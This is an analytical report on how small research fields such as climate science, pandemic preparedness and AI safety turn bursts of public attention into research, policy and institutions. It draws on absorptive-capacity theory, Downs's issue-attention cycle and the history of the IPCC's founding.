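# How Small Research Fields Absorb Sudden Public Attention

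## What it means for a small field to absorb attention

A research field with a few hundred specialists can become a matter of national politics within weeks. Ministers then want proposals, journalists want experts, funders want somewhere to send money, and governments want staff for offices that do not yet exist. Nobody can meet these demands as fast as they arise, because researchers take years to train, public budgets mostly change once a year, and a new agency usually needs legal authority before it can hire. In the meantime, the public may well turn to something else. The question is how much of the attention becomes research, policy and working institutions before it fades, and what limits that amount.

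Climate science had to absorb sudden public attention in 1988, after James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a US Senate committee on 23 June that global warming was already under way. Pandemic preparedness, the work of planning for outbreaks before they happen, faced the same problem in 2020, when the World Health Organization declared the new coronavirus an international emergency on 30 January and described COVID-19 as a pandemic on 11 March. The AI safety field, made up of researchers and policy specialists who work on preventing severe harm from advanced AI, faced it in 2023. An open letter of 22 March asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. On 30 May a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of several leading laboratories among others, ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

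### Small fields and bursts of attention

In this report, a small research field is a community of tens to about a thousand specialists, with few senior people and little standing in government before the attention comes. Sociologists of science have long studied a similar unit, the specialty. Sjögårde and Ahlgren (2019), in *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications*, adopt an earlier definition of a specialty as a self-organised network of researchers who work on similar topics, attend the same conferences, cite each other and publish in the same journals.

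Estimates of how many people a small field contains differ widely. Sjögårde and Ahlgren report Thomas Kuhn's figure of around 100 core researchers and a later estimate of about 1,000 researchers in all. De Visscher (2013), in *A new Price's estimate on the size of scientific specialties*, compares an old figure of about 100 with a revised one of 250 to 600. The estimates differ partly because some count only the core and others count everyone who publishes occasionally. For politics, the core is what matters. A field might have 600 members but only thirty whom a minister's office would consider calling. Climate science and pandemic preparedness fit the definition less neatly than AI safety does, since each could borrow people from a much larger neighboring profession (meteorology and public health).

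A burst of attention is a sharp rise, over weeks or months, in an issue's public and political prominence. It helps a field mainly because it can open what the political scientist John Kingdon called a policy window, a limited period in which officials are willing to act. Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle is the classic account of why the interest fades.

### Absorptive capacity, from firms to fields

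Management research has a large literature on the idea that an organisation can take in only so much at a time. Its founding paper, Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), sought to explain what lets a firm profit from knowledge that others have produced. They defined absorptive capacity as a firm's combined ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it, and apply it commercially. Their central claim is that all three abilities depend largely on what the firm already knows.

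Cohen and Levinthal's argument starts with individual learning. People remember new things by linking them to what they already know, so the more they know about a subject, the more easily they learn more. In one experiment Cohen and Levinthal cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students with no programming experience. In the psychology research they review, learning depends mainly on long, intensive practice, and brief exposure does little.

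A firm's capacity is more than the sum of its employees' capacities, because employees also have to pass information to one another. Some act as gatekeepers, who follow outside developments and translate them for colleagues, but gatekeepers are of limited use if their colleagues lack the background to understand them. Hiring alone can't supply what a firm lacks, because much of the knowledge that makes research useful inside a company concerns that company's own needs and routines, and people acquire it only by working there. Cohen and Levinthal cite earlier findings that new technical staff take considerable time to fit in.

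Absorptive capacity therefore accumulates, and a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving area can be shut out of it. It loses the knowledge it needs to recognize which developments matter, and by the time it notices one, catching up costs more than it would have earlier. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout". A firm must also already have some absorptive capacity to judge what it is worth.

Most of this applies to research fields as well as firms. What a field can offer in the first year of a burst of attention depends on what its members worked out beforehand. Able newcomers still take time to become useful, and a handful of well-connected experts cannot do all the translating between the field and outsiders. The lockout argument also applies to governments, perhaps better than it does to the field. A ministry with no specialist on its staff struggles to judge whether a confident proposal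 is sound, and for the same reason it struggles to see why it should have hired a specialist.

But a field has no manager, no payroll and no clear boundary. Nobody can move twenty people from one topic to a more urgent one, or rule that requests from government come before requests from the press. New money goes to separate universities, charities, companies and agencies, which then bid for the same people, so each may grow by hiring from the others while the field stays the same size. That size is itself uncertain, because the boundaries of a specialty are, as Sjögårde and Ahlgren describe them, "vague and fading rather than sharp". They are surely vaguest during a burst of attention, when researchers in neighbouring subjects have a reason to redescribe their work as part of the field.

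Cohen and Levinthal's firms absorb knowledge, whereas a field in a burst has to absorb attention, money and recruits. This is closer to an older use of "absorptive capacity" in development economics. Adler's *Absorptive Capacity* (1965), a Brookings Institution staff paper, is about how much capital or foreign aid a developing country can use productively.

### A loose term, and one meaning for it

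According to the foreword to Adler's paper, "absorptive capacity" meant different things to different people, and it still does. Scholars do not even agree on who coined the term. Easterby-Smith, Graça and colleagues (2008), in *Absorptive Capacity*, credit a 1989 article by Cohen and Levinthal. Volberda, Foss and Lyles (2009), in *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, credit a 1988 study of technology transfer by Kedia and Bhagat, although Adler's paper is more than twenty years older than both works.

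The more serious complaint is that people cite absorptive capacity without using it. Lane, Koka and Pathak, in *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity*, reviewed 289 papers from 14 journals and concluded that researchers took the idea for granted and no longer examined its assumptions. Easterby-Smith and colleagues report from that review that 64 of the papers discuss the concept fully and four make a significant attempt to extend it. The literature has kept growing, and Butler and Ferlie (2019), in *Developing Absorptive Capacity Theory for Public Service Organizations*, cite a tally of more than 10,000 publications.

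Song, Gnyawali and colleagues (2018), in *In search of precision in absorptive capacity research*, tried to make the concept more precise by separating what a firm invests in building knowledge, what it currently knows, and how knowledge spreads inside it. Pooling the statistical studies, they found that absorptive capacity had a positive effect on firms' results overall. Investment, the most commonly used measure, had the smallest average effect. The studies cover companies, so they apply only loosely to a research field with new money, but they do suggest that spending is a poor measure of capacity.

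The concept of absorptive capacity is also hard to apply to public bodies. Butler and Ferlie studied an English police force and an education partnership, and had to replace every stage of the leading model before it described what they saw. Easterby-Smith and colleagues followed a hospital trust and two companies, and concluded that earlier work had neglected power. At one of the companies, an internet business with about 200 employees, the training manager saw that a firm it had taken over looked after its customers better. To get that firm's methods adopted, the training manager had to fight the sales manager, who eventually left. Pedota (2026), in *Minds and machines*, objects that the concept assumes only humans learn, which AI puts in doubt. If that is right, a count of trained people will understate what a field can take in.

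In this report, a field's absorptive capacity is the rate at which it can turn new attention, money and recruits into sound research, policy and institutions. A field that funds anything with the right keywords in the title spends money quickly, but it doesn't absorb that money in this sense because it isn't selecting for sound work.

The definition also leaves out opposition. A government may reject a good proposal because an industry dislikes it or because it costs too much, which is a different failure from having no good proposal. The quarrel at the internet company shows how easily the two can be confused. If the definition counted the sales manager's resistance as low capacity, then low capacity could explain every disappointment, and no evidence could count against that explanation.

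### From attention to institutions

It takes several steps to turn public worry into a lasting institution. Somebody has to write proposals specific enough for an official to adopt, find people who can do the work, and get money to them. Governments set up offices, and those offices have to keep their staff and budgets after the worry has passed. The order varies, since money sometimes comes before people and new offices write proposals of their own. But the same few senior people are involved in nearly every step. They draft the proposals, sit on the grant panels, interview the candidates and supervise the recruits, so time they spend on one task leaves less for the others.

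A field can grow only as fast as its slowest step, or bottleneck, allows. Suppose, with invented figures, that funders can pay for 100 new researchers a year, 60 suitable people apply, and senior staff have time to supervise 20. The field gains 20 researchers. Doubling the money or the number of applicants would still give 20, but adding a supervisor would raise the total. Growing quickly also costs more than growing by the same amount slowly, and economists call this extra expense an adjustment cost.

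METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the capabilities of advanced AI models. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said in 2026 that it could already raise the money it needed but was held back by a shortage of people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider interview. METR then had 35 staff and was offering salaries of up to $503,000. Yet *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of people due to finish research fellowships in the field during 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500. Employers have a reason to overstate a shortage, but Barnes's account and the fellowship figure could both be true if many people who finish fellowships are not yet ready for jobs like those at METR.

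### An invented example

Delays matter as well as rates, because a burst of attention ends and every step takes time before it yields anything. Suppose a government decides to set up an office at the start of a burst lasting 24 months. Authorising the office takes 8 months, recruiting its staff takes 9, and the recruits need 6 more to learn the work. These steps happen one after another, so the office is fully useful only after 23 months, 1 month before the burst ends.

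If the government cuts recruitment from 9 months to 4, preparation falls from 23 months to 18, and the useful part of the 24-month burst grows from 1 month to 6. Shortening preparation by about a fifth has such a large effect because the useful time is the small difference between two large numbers, the length of the burst and the sum of the delays.

| Version of the invented case | Authorise (months) | Recruit (months) | Learn (months) | Useful months out of 24 |
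|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Faster recruitment | 8 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Recruits who already know the work | 8 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Both changes | 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |

When supervision limits the number of new researchers, improving anything else does not increase that number. Delays in consecutive steps add up, so saving a month on any step shortens the total by the same amount, and the longest step deserves attention mainly because it has the most time to cut. Overlapping the steps also helps. If officials start recruiting 3 months before the formal authority comes through, the starting case has 4 useful months instead of 1.

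This calculation is harsh in one respect, because it gives no value to anything after month 24. An office that is ready late can keep working if its budget survives, and it will have trained staff when the next burst of attention comes. But it will have missed the period when ministers were inclined to act on its advice.

The 24-month length of the burst is also the one figure that nobody in the field controls. If the burst lasted 18 months instead, staff in the starting case would finish training 5 months after officials lost interest. With faster recruitment, preparations would finish just as the attention ran out.

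## How long public attention lasts

The 24-month burst in the invented example was a guess. The American economist Anthony Downs considered how long public attention lasts in his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, which Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reprints at length. Americans had recently become very worried about pollution, and Downs wanted to know why their worry had grown much faster than the pollution had, and how long it would last. He gave no number of months, but he described a sequence, the issue-attention cycle, that he thought most important domestic problems go through, usually without being solved by the end.

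### Downs's five stages

Downs's cycle starts with a pre-problem stage, when a few experts or campaigners know that something is badly wrong but the public pays little attention. Downs said that conditions are usually worse at this stage than later, when people care. A dramatic series of events then sets off what he called "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". People are frightened, but they also expect society to fix the problem fairly quickly and without reorganising itself, partly because American voters press their politicians to promise this.

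In the third stage, people learn how much money and sacrifice a solution would require. Many problems come from arrangements that benefit millions of people. Cars, for instance, cause traffic jams and smog but also let people go where they like. As people realize this, their interest gradually declines, which is the fourth stage. Some get discouraged, some feel threatened and try not to think about the problem, and others get bored. By then, another problem has usually begun to alarm the public and draw its attention away.

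Downs called the last stage the post-problem stage, a "twilight realm" in which interest is low but occasionally revives. He argued that an issue does not fall all the way back to where it began, because the programmes and offices that governments create at the height of interest almost always survive, and a once-famous problem can recapture attention or become attached to whatever issue has replaced it. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, the agency behind President Johnson's War on Poverty, which still existed in 1972 although poverty had faded as a public issue. But the federal government replaced the office with a successor agency in 1975 and abolished that agency in 1981.

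Not every problem goes through the cycle, and Downs thought those that do generally have three traits to some degree. Most people do not suffer from the problem (he estimated that usually less than 15% of the population does). The arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problem is not exciting, or is no longer exciting. The conditions behind the urban riots of the 1960s, for example, stopped being exciting once television had no more riots to show.

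Anthony Downs expected some issues to fade from public attention more slowly than others. In 1972 he placed the environment in the third stage of his issue-attention cycle, but he thought it would hold public attention for a while. *A visibilidade de desastres ecológicos no século XXI* (Fortunato and Penteado, 2018), a Brazilian review of work on the cycle, lists his reasons. Pollution was visible and threatened almost everyone, and people could blame it on a few rich and powerful culprits. An anti-pollution industry would have a commercial interest in the subject, and the idea of improving the environment was vague enough that nearly anybody could claim to be doing it.

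Fortunato and Penteado also discuss critics such as the political scientist Michael Howlett, who objected that the cycle is really a straight line, that Downs was vague about which problems count, and that empirical studies had found no trace of it. They reject the last objection because several studies did find the pattern. The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. Downs set no limits on how long each stage lasts, so almost any rise and fall in attention fits his cycle, and it is of little use to a field that needs to know whether it has 12 months or 48.

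### Counting agencies

Downs relied on his impression of the public mood, whereas Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the cycle by counting changes in the structure of the US federal bureaucracy. Using the government's official manual, they coded every change they could find between 4 March 1933 and 1 July 1982, a total of 2,071 events. Each was an initiation (a new organisation), a succession (one or more new organisations replacing an old one in the same line of work) or a termination. They preferred organisations to budgets as a sign of political interest because a budget can grow automatically, for example when more people qualify for a benefit, whereas somebody has to decide to set up an agency.

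Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. Agriculture and commerce were busiest in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare and transportation in the 1960s, and health and energy in the 1970s. The share of an area's activity that fell in its peak decade varied a good deal; it was 67% for the environment but only 29% for natural resources.

The measure of public concern came from 79 Gallup polls, taken from 1935 to 1981, that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Twelve policy areas came up often enough to compare. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as concern in seven areas, in the decade after in four, and before concern only in social welfare. The match was looser for new organisations alone, which peaked in the same decade as concern in five areas, the decade after in four and the decade before in three.

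Government does seem to respond to public concern, or at least to move with it. But the method groups events by decade, which is too coarse to show how many months public attention to a field will last. If concern peaked in 1969 and agencies followed in 1970, the method would put them a decade apart, but it would treat concern in 1961 and agencies in 1969 as simultaneous.

Peters and Hogwood also tested Downs's claim that attention settles above its old level. They report that in five areas (defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation) activity was on average 66% greater after the peak decade than before it. This average is less reliable than it looks. Education peaks in the 1970s, where their data stop, so it has no later period to compare. Housing peaked in the 1940s and does have later data, but it is not among the five. The decades also differ in length, since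 their "1930s" covers under seven years and their "1970s" runs to mid-1982. Dividing their counts by the actual number of years gives a more mixed result for the five areas with data on both sides of the peak.

| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes a year before the peak | Changes a year after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
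| Social welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Activity settled at a higher level in three areas and a lower one in two. Defence is probably weak evidence about public attention, because it compares the Depression with the Cold War. The method also gives a tiny bureau the same weight as a large department, counts abolishing an agency as activity, and covers only one country. Downs may still be right about the higher level, but these results give his claim only modest support.

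After the peak, governments spent years replacing the many bodies they had founded in a hurry. In commerce, successions rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. In agriculture they reached 82% in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood give several reasons, including changed priorities and problems that had gone away, but one is that governments make mistakes when they do a lot in a short time. Correcting those mistakes a decade later was an adjustment cost of the kind described earlier.

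### Officials keep a different clock

Officials can gain or lose interest on their own schedule. The standard account of this is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which describes three largely independent streams in government: the problems officials recognise, the proposals specialists have worked out, and politics (elections, changes of personnel and the national mood). A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics shift, and somebody must then attach a proposal to that problem or political change before the window closes. It may close because officials feel they have dealt with the matter or have tried and failed, because key people have changed jobs, or because nobody has a workable proposal.

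In Downs's account, an episode of public attention ends when the public gets bored. Kingdon's policy window can open without public alarm, for example because a new minister cares about the issue, and it can close while the public is as worried as ever.

Dramatic events open many of these windows. Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), called them focusing events and defined them as sudden, fairly rare, harmful or potentially harmful, and known to the public and policymakers at practically the same moment. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that how much policy followed an event depended a good deal on whether specialists had organised beforehand to make use of it. A community of scientists and engineers pressed for better policy after each earthquake, while the equivalent community for hurricanes was much weaker. Birkland therefore credits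 small fields with more influence than Downs does.

In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that most policies barely change from year to year because a push in one direction provokes a push back, much as a thermostat responds to falling temperatures with more heat. They call this negative feedback. Sometimes the process becomes self-reinforcing. Politicians talk about an issue, the public worries more, more politicians take it up, and each change makes the next one easier. Policy then changes sharply, as when Congress created Medicare in 1965, and afterwards settles down again. They call this pattern of long stability and short upheaval punctuated equilibrium.

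Downs thought of new programmes as something left over from a burst of attention. Baumgartner and Jones consider them the main result, since politicians remake institutions during an upheaval and those institutions then hold policy in place, perhaps for decades. Baumgartner points out in *Policy Competition and Friction* that the people who enacted a policy are usually still in power, or at least the offices running it last a long time. If that is right, the length of a burst matters less to a field than whether the field has something to contribute in the few months when officials are designing the new institution. A field that is late may find the design very hard to change.

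### Climate: a slow fall and several returns

It took more than bad news to start the 1988 burst of attention to global warming. According to Spencer Weart's history for the American Institute of Physics (AIP), 1980, 1981 and 1983 were the hottest years since good records began, yet the public was indifferent. Ungar (1992), in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, argued that scientists' warnings caught on only when they could "piggyback" on the heat and drought of the summer of 1988, which people could feel for themselves. On this view, attention then fell because people became less willing to listen as their memory of the drought faded.

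Dunwoody's *Setting The Agenda On Global Warming* describes how the communication researcher Craig Trumbo tracked attention to global warming from 1981 to 1992. He measured coverage in newspapers, news magazines, television and the science press, along with the responses of several segments of the public. All seven measures rose together to a peak between 1989 and 1990, then declined steadily until the data ended.

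In the same study's polls, the share of the public that had heard of the greenhouse effect rose from 40% in 1987 to 86% within a few years. Concern rose until 1989, when "extremely concerned" people far outnumbered the "moderately concerned", but by 1993 the two groups were the same size. The share of people who ranked global warming as the most important environmental problem peaked at 12% in November 1989 and was otherwise between 5% and 9%. People still knew about the problem but felt much less urgency, so the higher plateau Downs described is clear in the awareness figures and hard to see in the rankings.

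Public attention to climate was still growing in November 1989, 17 months after James Hansen's Senate testimony. At the same point in the invented example, the government had only just finished recruiting. Attention then declined for at least two years. The figures are too coarse to show the month in which attention halved, but the whole burst lasted about four years, twice the length assumed in the example.

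Dunwoody also concludes from Trumbo's work that coverage may affect politicians more than it affects the public. If so, a field that wants to know whether it still has attention should count news stories before it looks at polls. It should also notice whom reporters are quoting, because they may stop using the field's researchers as sources while still covering its subject. Trumbo's *Constructing climate change*, a study of a decade of climate reporting in five national newspapers, divides the coverage into three phases by sources and framing.

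McComas and Shanahan (1999), as summarised by Fortunato and Penteado, found a cycle like Downs's in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* between 1980 and 1995, but thought Downs had neglected the narratives that journalists build around an issue. A longer series makes the single cycle less convincing. In *Climate change and journalistic norms*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2007) collected 4,887 articles from four leading US newspapers and 293 segments from the network evening news from 1988 to 2004, and found that coverage peaked in 1990, 1992, 1997, 2001–02 and 2004. The 1992 peak seems to conflict with the steady decline Trumbo found, but the two studies counted different outlets in different ways. The Rio Earth Summit that June, attended by 115 heads of state, could also have raised the year's newspaper total without reversing the general decline.

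Boykoff and Boykoff conclude that Downs's model is inadequate. Global warming grew steadily more serious while coverage rose and fell, so they argue that the nature of the issue cannot explain the pattern. In their account, journalists want novelty, drama and personalities, so they return to a slow problem when there is a summit or a quarrel to report. Examples are the 1997 Kyoto conference, before which the US Senate passed a 95–0 resolution against the treaty, and George W. Bush's rejection of the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. The criticism is a bit unfair to Downs, who allowed for "spasmodic recurrences of interest", though five peaks in 17 years seems more than that phrase suggests.

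Meadows (1995), a column by the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, complained that reporters by then discussed the environment only on Earth Day, but predicted that it would be "hot again". Attention returned with Kyoto less than three years later. In *Has the latest climate change issue-attention cycle peaked?*, Hulme asked whether 2021 was another peak. It seems to have been one in Europe and North America, where coverage has fallen since that year's Glasgow conference, according to Report Earth's *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*. The University of Colorado (2026), whose researchers count climate stories around the world, put the fall for 2025 at 14%. Some of the British decline may not be real, because reporters there now write about "net zero" without always using the words that the Colorado researchers search for.

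### Pandemics: attention to the disease, not to the next one

COVID-19 does not fit the first of Downs's traits. It disrupted nearly everyone's life, so people did not need news coverage to remind them of it. Peters and Hogwood had already distinguished such cases, remarking that the Second World War could hardly have faded from public attention as Downs's issues do.

Concern fell quickly once daily life recovered. Each January, the Pew Research Center asks Americans which issues should be top priorities for the president and Congress. The share who said dealing with the coronavirus should be one fell from 78% in 2021 to 60% in 2022 and 26% in 2023. It more than halved between 22 and 34 months after the World Health Organization first described the outbreak as a pandemic. Mpox in 2022 and bird flu in American dairy herds in 2024 made the news but did not bring concern back to anywhere near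 its earlier level.

Public concern does not always fade, because a frightening event can leave people with a lasting fear of another. A Cato Institute paper on American opinion about war and terrorism notes that anxiety about terrorism persisted after the attacks of September 2001, when it might reasonably have been expected to wane. People may find it easier to stay afraid of an enemy than of a virus, though that is speculation.

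These polls have a further limitation for the specialists, because Pew asked about the coronavirus and their subject is the next pandemic. That subject fits Downs's traits almost perfectly, since nobody is suffering from it yet, the money for it has to come from people who would like to spend it on something else, and stockpiles and surveillance are dull. The two subjects looked like one during 2020, but the difference became clear as the emergency eased. A field that mistook the public's interest in COVID-19 for an interest in preparedness would have overestimated how long it would have the public's attention.

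### AI: steady worry and a second rise

Worry about AI has hardly faded since 2023. In December 2022, Pew found that 38% of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was 52% by August 2023, after that spring's open letters, and still 50% in June 2025.

These polls measure how people feel, though, and someone can stay worried about AI for years while rarely thinking about it. President Biden signed an executive order on the safety of AI on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later. Over the same period the public's answers to Pew hardly changed. Kingdon's account, unlike Downs's, allows for what happened here, when an election closed the window while the public was as uneasy as before. The polls would have been a poor guide to how long the American government would stay receptive.

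Political attention rose again in 2026, the year of the episode over Mythos, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. This could be one of the recurrences Downs described, but the traits he listed explain it better, because AI has only two of them. Most people do not think of themselves as its victims, and both its many users and some very powerful companies benefit from it. But AI has not become boring, because developers keep releasing new systems. These give journalists the novelty that Boykoff and Boykoff say they need, even when there is no summit to report. Several of the reasons Downs gave for lasting attention to the environment also apply to AI. The possible harm extends to everyone, there are a few rich firms to blame, and "AI safety" is a loose enough phrase for many people to claim to be working on it.

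Public attention has returned only once, which is not much basis for a forecast. The rises in 2023 and 2026 were three years apart, while the high points of climate coverage from 1990 to 2004 were two to five years apart. A student who began a doctorate at a British university in autumn 2023 because of the first rise would have been finishing it during the second.

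## Proposals prepared in advance: climate change after 1988

A government that starts looking for ideas only after the public is alarmed may still be looking when the alarm has passed. If a burst of attention lasts two to four years, much of what officials adopt during it must already exist when it begins.

### Why officials take what exists

In *Multiple streams analysis*, Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) set out John Kingdon's argument that officials' attention jumps quickly from one problem to the next, while a workable proposal for a major change takes far longer to develop. In his account, specialists therefore develop solutions they believe in, sometimes for quite different purposes, and then wait for a problem to which they can attach them.

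Kingdon compared the specialists' world to the "primeval soup" in which life began. In the extracts from his book in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, researchers, congressional staff, budget analysts and interest groups try out ideas on one another over lunch, in papers, at hearings and in draft bills. They revise their ideas after objections and propose them again, and some ideas merge. He called this "softening up" and thought it often took years. The ideas that survive tend to be workable, fit the specialists' own values and have a tolerable cost. They also tend to be ideas that the public would accept and elected politicians might be receptive to.

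Only the first test is a research question in the ordinary sense. A field whose members all work in university science departments can show that an idea would work and still have nothing useful to say about its cost or its chances in a legislature.

Cairney and Zahariadis also draw out the claim that attention to a problem may rise and stay high only when policymakers know that a solution exists. If so, having a proposal ready could help a field prolong a burst of attention as well as make better use of it. The evidence for this is thin. Researchers have applied Kingdon's framework widely (one count found 311 serious applications between 2000 and 2014), but Cairney and Zahariadis worry that its terms are loose enough to fit almost any case. The framework is more useful for suggesting what to look for in a case than for proving what caused it.

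### Villach and a weak advisory group

Climate scientists had been working to gain acceptance for their ideas for some time before 1988. In October 1985, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the International Council of Scientific Unions brought experts to Villach, Austria, for the last of three workshops. Few politicians were paying attention. According to the legal scholar Daniel Bodansky, the US government's participants attended without instructions.

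*Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) gives the fullest account of what followed. The scientists at Villach concluded that in the first half of the twenty-first century the world could warm by more than at any time in human history. They were alarmed partly because they had counted gases other than carbon dioxide, such as methane, which brought the equivalent of a doubling of carbon dioxide forward to about 2030. They recommended that scientists and policymakers start examining policies together, and asked the three sponsors for a small task force that could, if necessary, begin work towards a treaty.

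Nine months later, the sponsors set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and each chose two of its six members. One member, the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, later recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". The group did not have to report to governments or even to its sponsors' governing bodies, and an observer compared its members to private consultants for the three organisations' heads. Another member, Gordon Goodman, raised money from the Rockefeller Brothers Fund for two workshops in autumn 1987, at Villach and at Bellagio in Italy. Participants proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala objects that the science could not support one threshold for the whole world, and that how much warming is tolerable is a value judgement that scientists were not specially qualified to make.

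He blames the group's faults on its sponsors' haste in setting it up during the euphoria after Villach. The scientists had a finding ready but no plan for an institution that would make governments listen to it.

### Why governments wanted their own panel

UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, had just helped bring about the Vienna Convention of 1985, a general agreement to protect the ozone layer, and he wanted a similar treaty for climate at once. He wrote to the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, urging action.

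The letter went to a board of US agencies that disagreed on most issues. Hecht and Tirpak (1995), in *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, describe the argument from the point of view of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), where both worked. The EPA and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty, but most of the other agencies thought the evidence was too weak to justify expensive action. The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it. Agrawala suspects that rivalry was also a motive. The department was running its own assessment, which competed with the Villach workshops for many of the same scientists. Its officials had tried to promote that assessment at Villach, with little success.

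The agencies could agree only to ask governments to assess the science together. Some officials hoped this would delay policy decisions. Others remembered that a scientific assessment had helped build agreement on ozone. The proposal also suited people who did not want Tolba to run climate policy as he had run ozone policy, because UNEP would share control with WMO.

Other governments had their own reasons to agree. Limiting greenhouse gases would affect energy and farming in every country, so none wanted to leave the subject to a handful of experts. Bolin told a colleague that many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. *Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the panel, adds that the US government probably wanted more control over any discussion of limits on emissions, for which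 no other political forum yet existed. Allan (2014), an annotated bibliography of work on climate governance, more bluntly describes the panel as a way to "reassert governmental control" over the science. The choice was risky because none of the earlier large scientific assessments had involved governments so closely.

WMO's executive council approved an "intergovernmental mechanism" in June 1987, a year before James Hansen's Senate testimony. Agrawala stresses the date because many accounts, including one by a participant at Bellagio, attribute the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to the workshops and the summer of 1988. Governments had already decided to create the panel before that summer, though the heat may well have raised interest in it.

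### The summer of 1988

Hansen testified that he was 99% certain the unusual warmth of the 1980s was not due to chance. Four days later, more than 300 scientists, officials and others from 46 countries met in Toronto, at the Canadian government's invitation, for a conference on the changing atmosphere. The timing was a coincidence, since the conference had taken two years to plan.

The people who wrote the conference statement had also been preparing for years, and because the field was so small, the same few people carried the ideas from one meeting to the next. The copy of the statement in the United Nations' *The Changing Atmosphere* (1988) lists the drafting committee, which included Goodman, from the advisory group; Jill Jäger, who edited the report of the Villach and Bellagio workshops; Michael Oppenheimer, who had taken part in them; and Peter Usher, who had advised Tolba on ozone.

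The statement's best-known request was that countries cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 20% from 1988 levels by 2005, as an "initial global goal". About half of the cut would come from using energy more efficiently and half from changing its sources. In the full text from the World Conference on the Changing Atmosphere (1988), the working group on energy offered a 20% cut as "a challenging target", but the main statement presented it more firmly, listing it among the actions that governments should take. The statement also included an estimate that stabilising the amount of carbon dioxide in the air would require cuts of more than 50%. The conference published the 20% target before anyone had worked out how to meet it, and recommended a detailed study of what the efficiency and supply targets would involve.

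The target had hardly been through what Kingdon calls the policy soup, where specialists debate and revise proposals. Its cost was also unknown, but it caught on anyway. Hecht and Tirpak trace the argument over "targets and timetables" to the Toronto conference, though they give the target's deadline as 2000. By 1991 Germany had proposed a cut of 25–30% by 2005, and several other rich countries had promised to stabilize their emissions by a fixed date.

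The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) first met in November 1988, 17 months after the WMO resolution, and finished its first report 21 months later, in August 1990. If officials had begun only after Hansen's testimony and worked at the same speed, the panel would have first met in November 1989, the month when American concern about global warming peaked in polls. Its report would have appeared in August 1991, six months after treaty talks had begun. These dates are rough estimates, since officials under pressure might have moved faster. When they did so in 1986, however, they produced only an advisory group.

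### What the field had and what it lacked

The IPCC divided its work among three groups. British scientists led the group on the science, a Soviet meteorologist led the one on impacts, and a US State Department official led the one on possible responses.

The science group could draw on decades of theory, measurements and computer models. Its 1990 report concluded that, without changes in policy, the world would probably warm faster over the next century than at any time in 10,000 years. Hecht and Tirpak call this report first rate and the other two groups' reports uneven. The impacts group had few global studies to work from and no time to do new ones, so it largely compiled research already under way. Governments came to use the response group to rehearse their positions for the treaty talks.

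The field had no agreed account of what cutting emissions would cost. The figures that reached American policymakers in 1990 and 1991 could support almost any opinion:

| Who made the estimate | What it found |
|---|---|
| White House Council of Economic Advisers | Switching to cleaner energy could cost between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion by 2100 |
| Congressional Budget Office | Phasing in a carbon tax would affect national output by 1–2% |
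| Congress's Office of Technology Assessment | The US could cut emissions by about 30% within 25 years at minimal cost |

European governments mostly relied on simple models in which saving energy paid for itself, and few had studied the effect on the whole economy. Hecht and Tirpak consider the disagreement over costs a compelling reason why the Americans refused to accept a binding target, but it was not the only one. By April 1992 the EPA and the Department of Energy had agreed that existing programmes would bring US emissions in 2000 to within 6% of the level the Europeans wanted, and senior White House officials still refused to accept a binding target.

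Legal work on a climate treaty also started late. For ozone, UNEP had set up a working group of legal and technical experts in 1981, four years before governments signed the convention. Canada invited legal experts to discuss a climate treaty only in February 1989, and a small task force first met that October. In December 1990 the UN General Assembly assigned the treaty to a negotiating committee, which had 18 months to finish before the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. At the committee's first meeting, in February 1991, 76 people spoke in three days, and delegates spent much of the remaining time on procedure and electing officers. The committee's chairman, the French diplomat Jean Ripert, later said that the IPCC's response group had at least saved the negotiators from starting from nothing.

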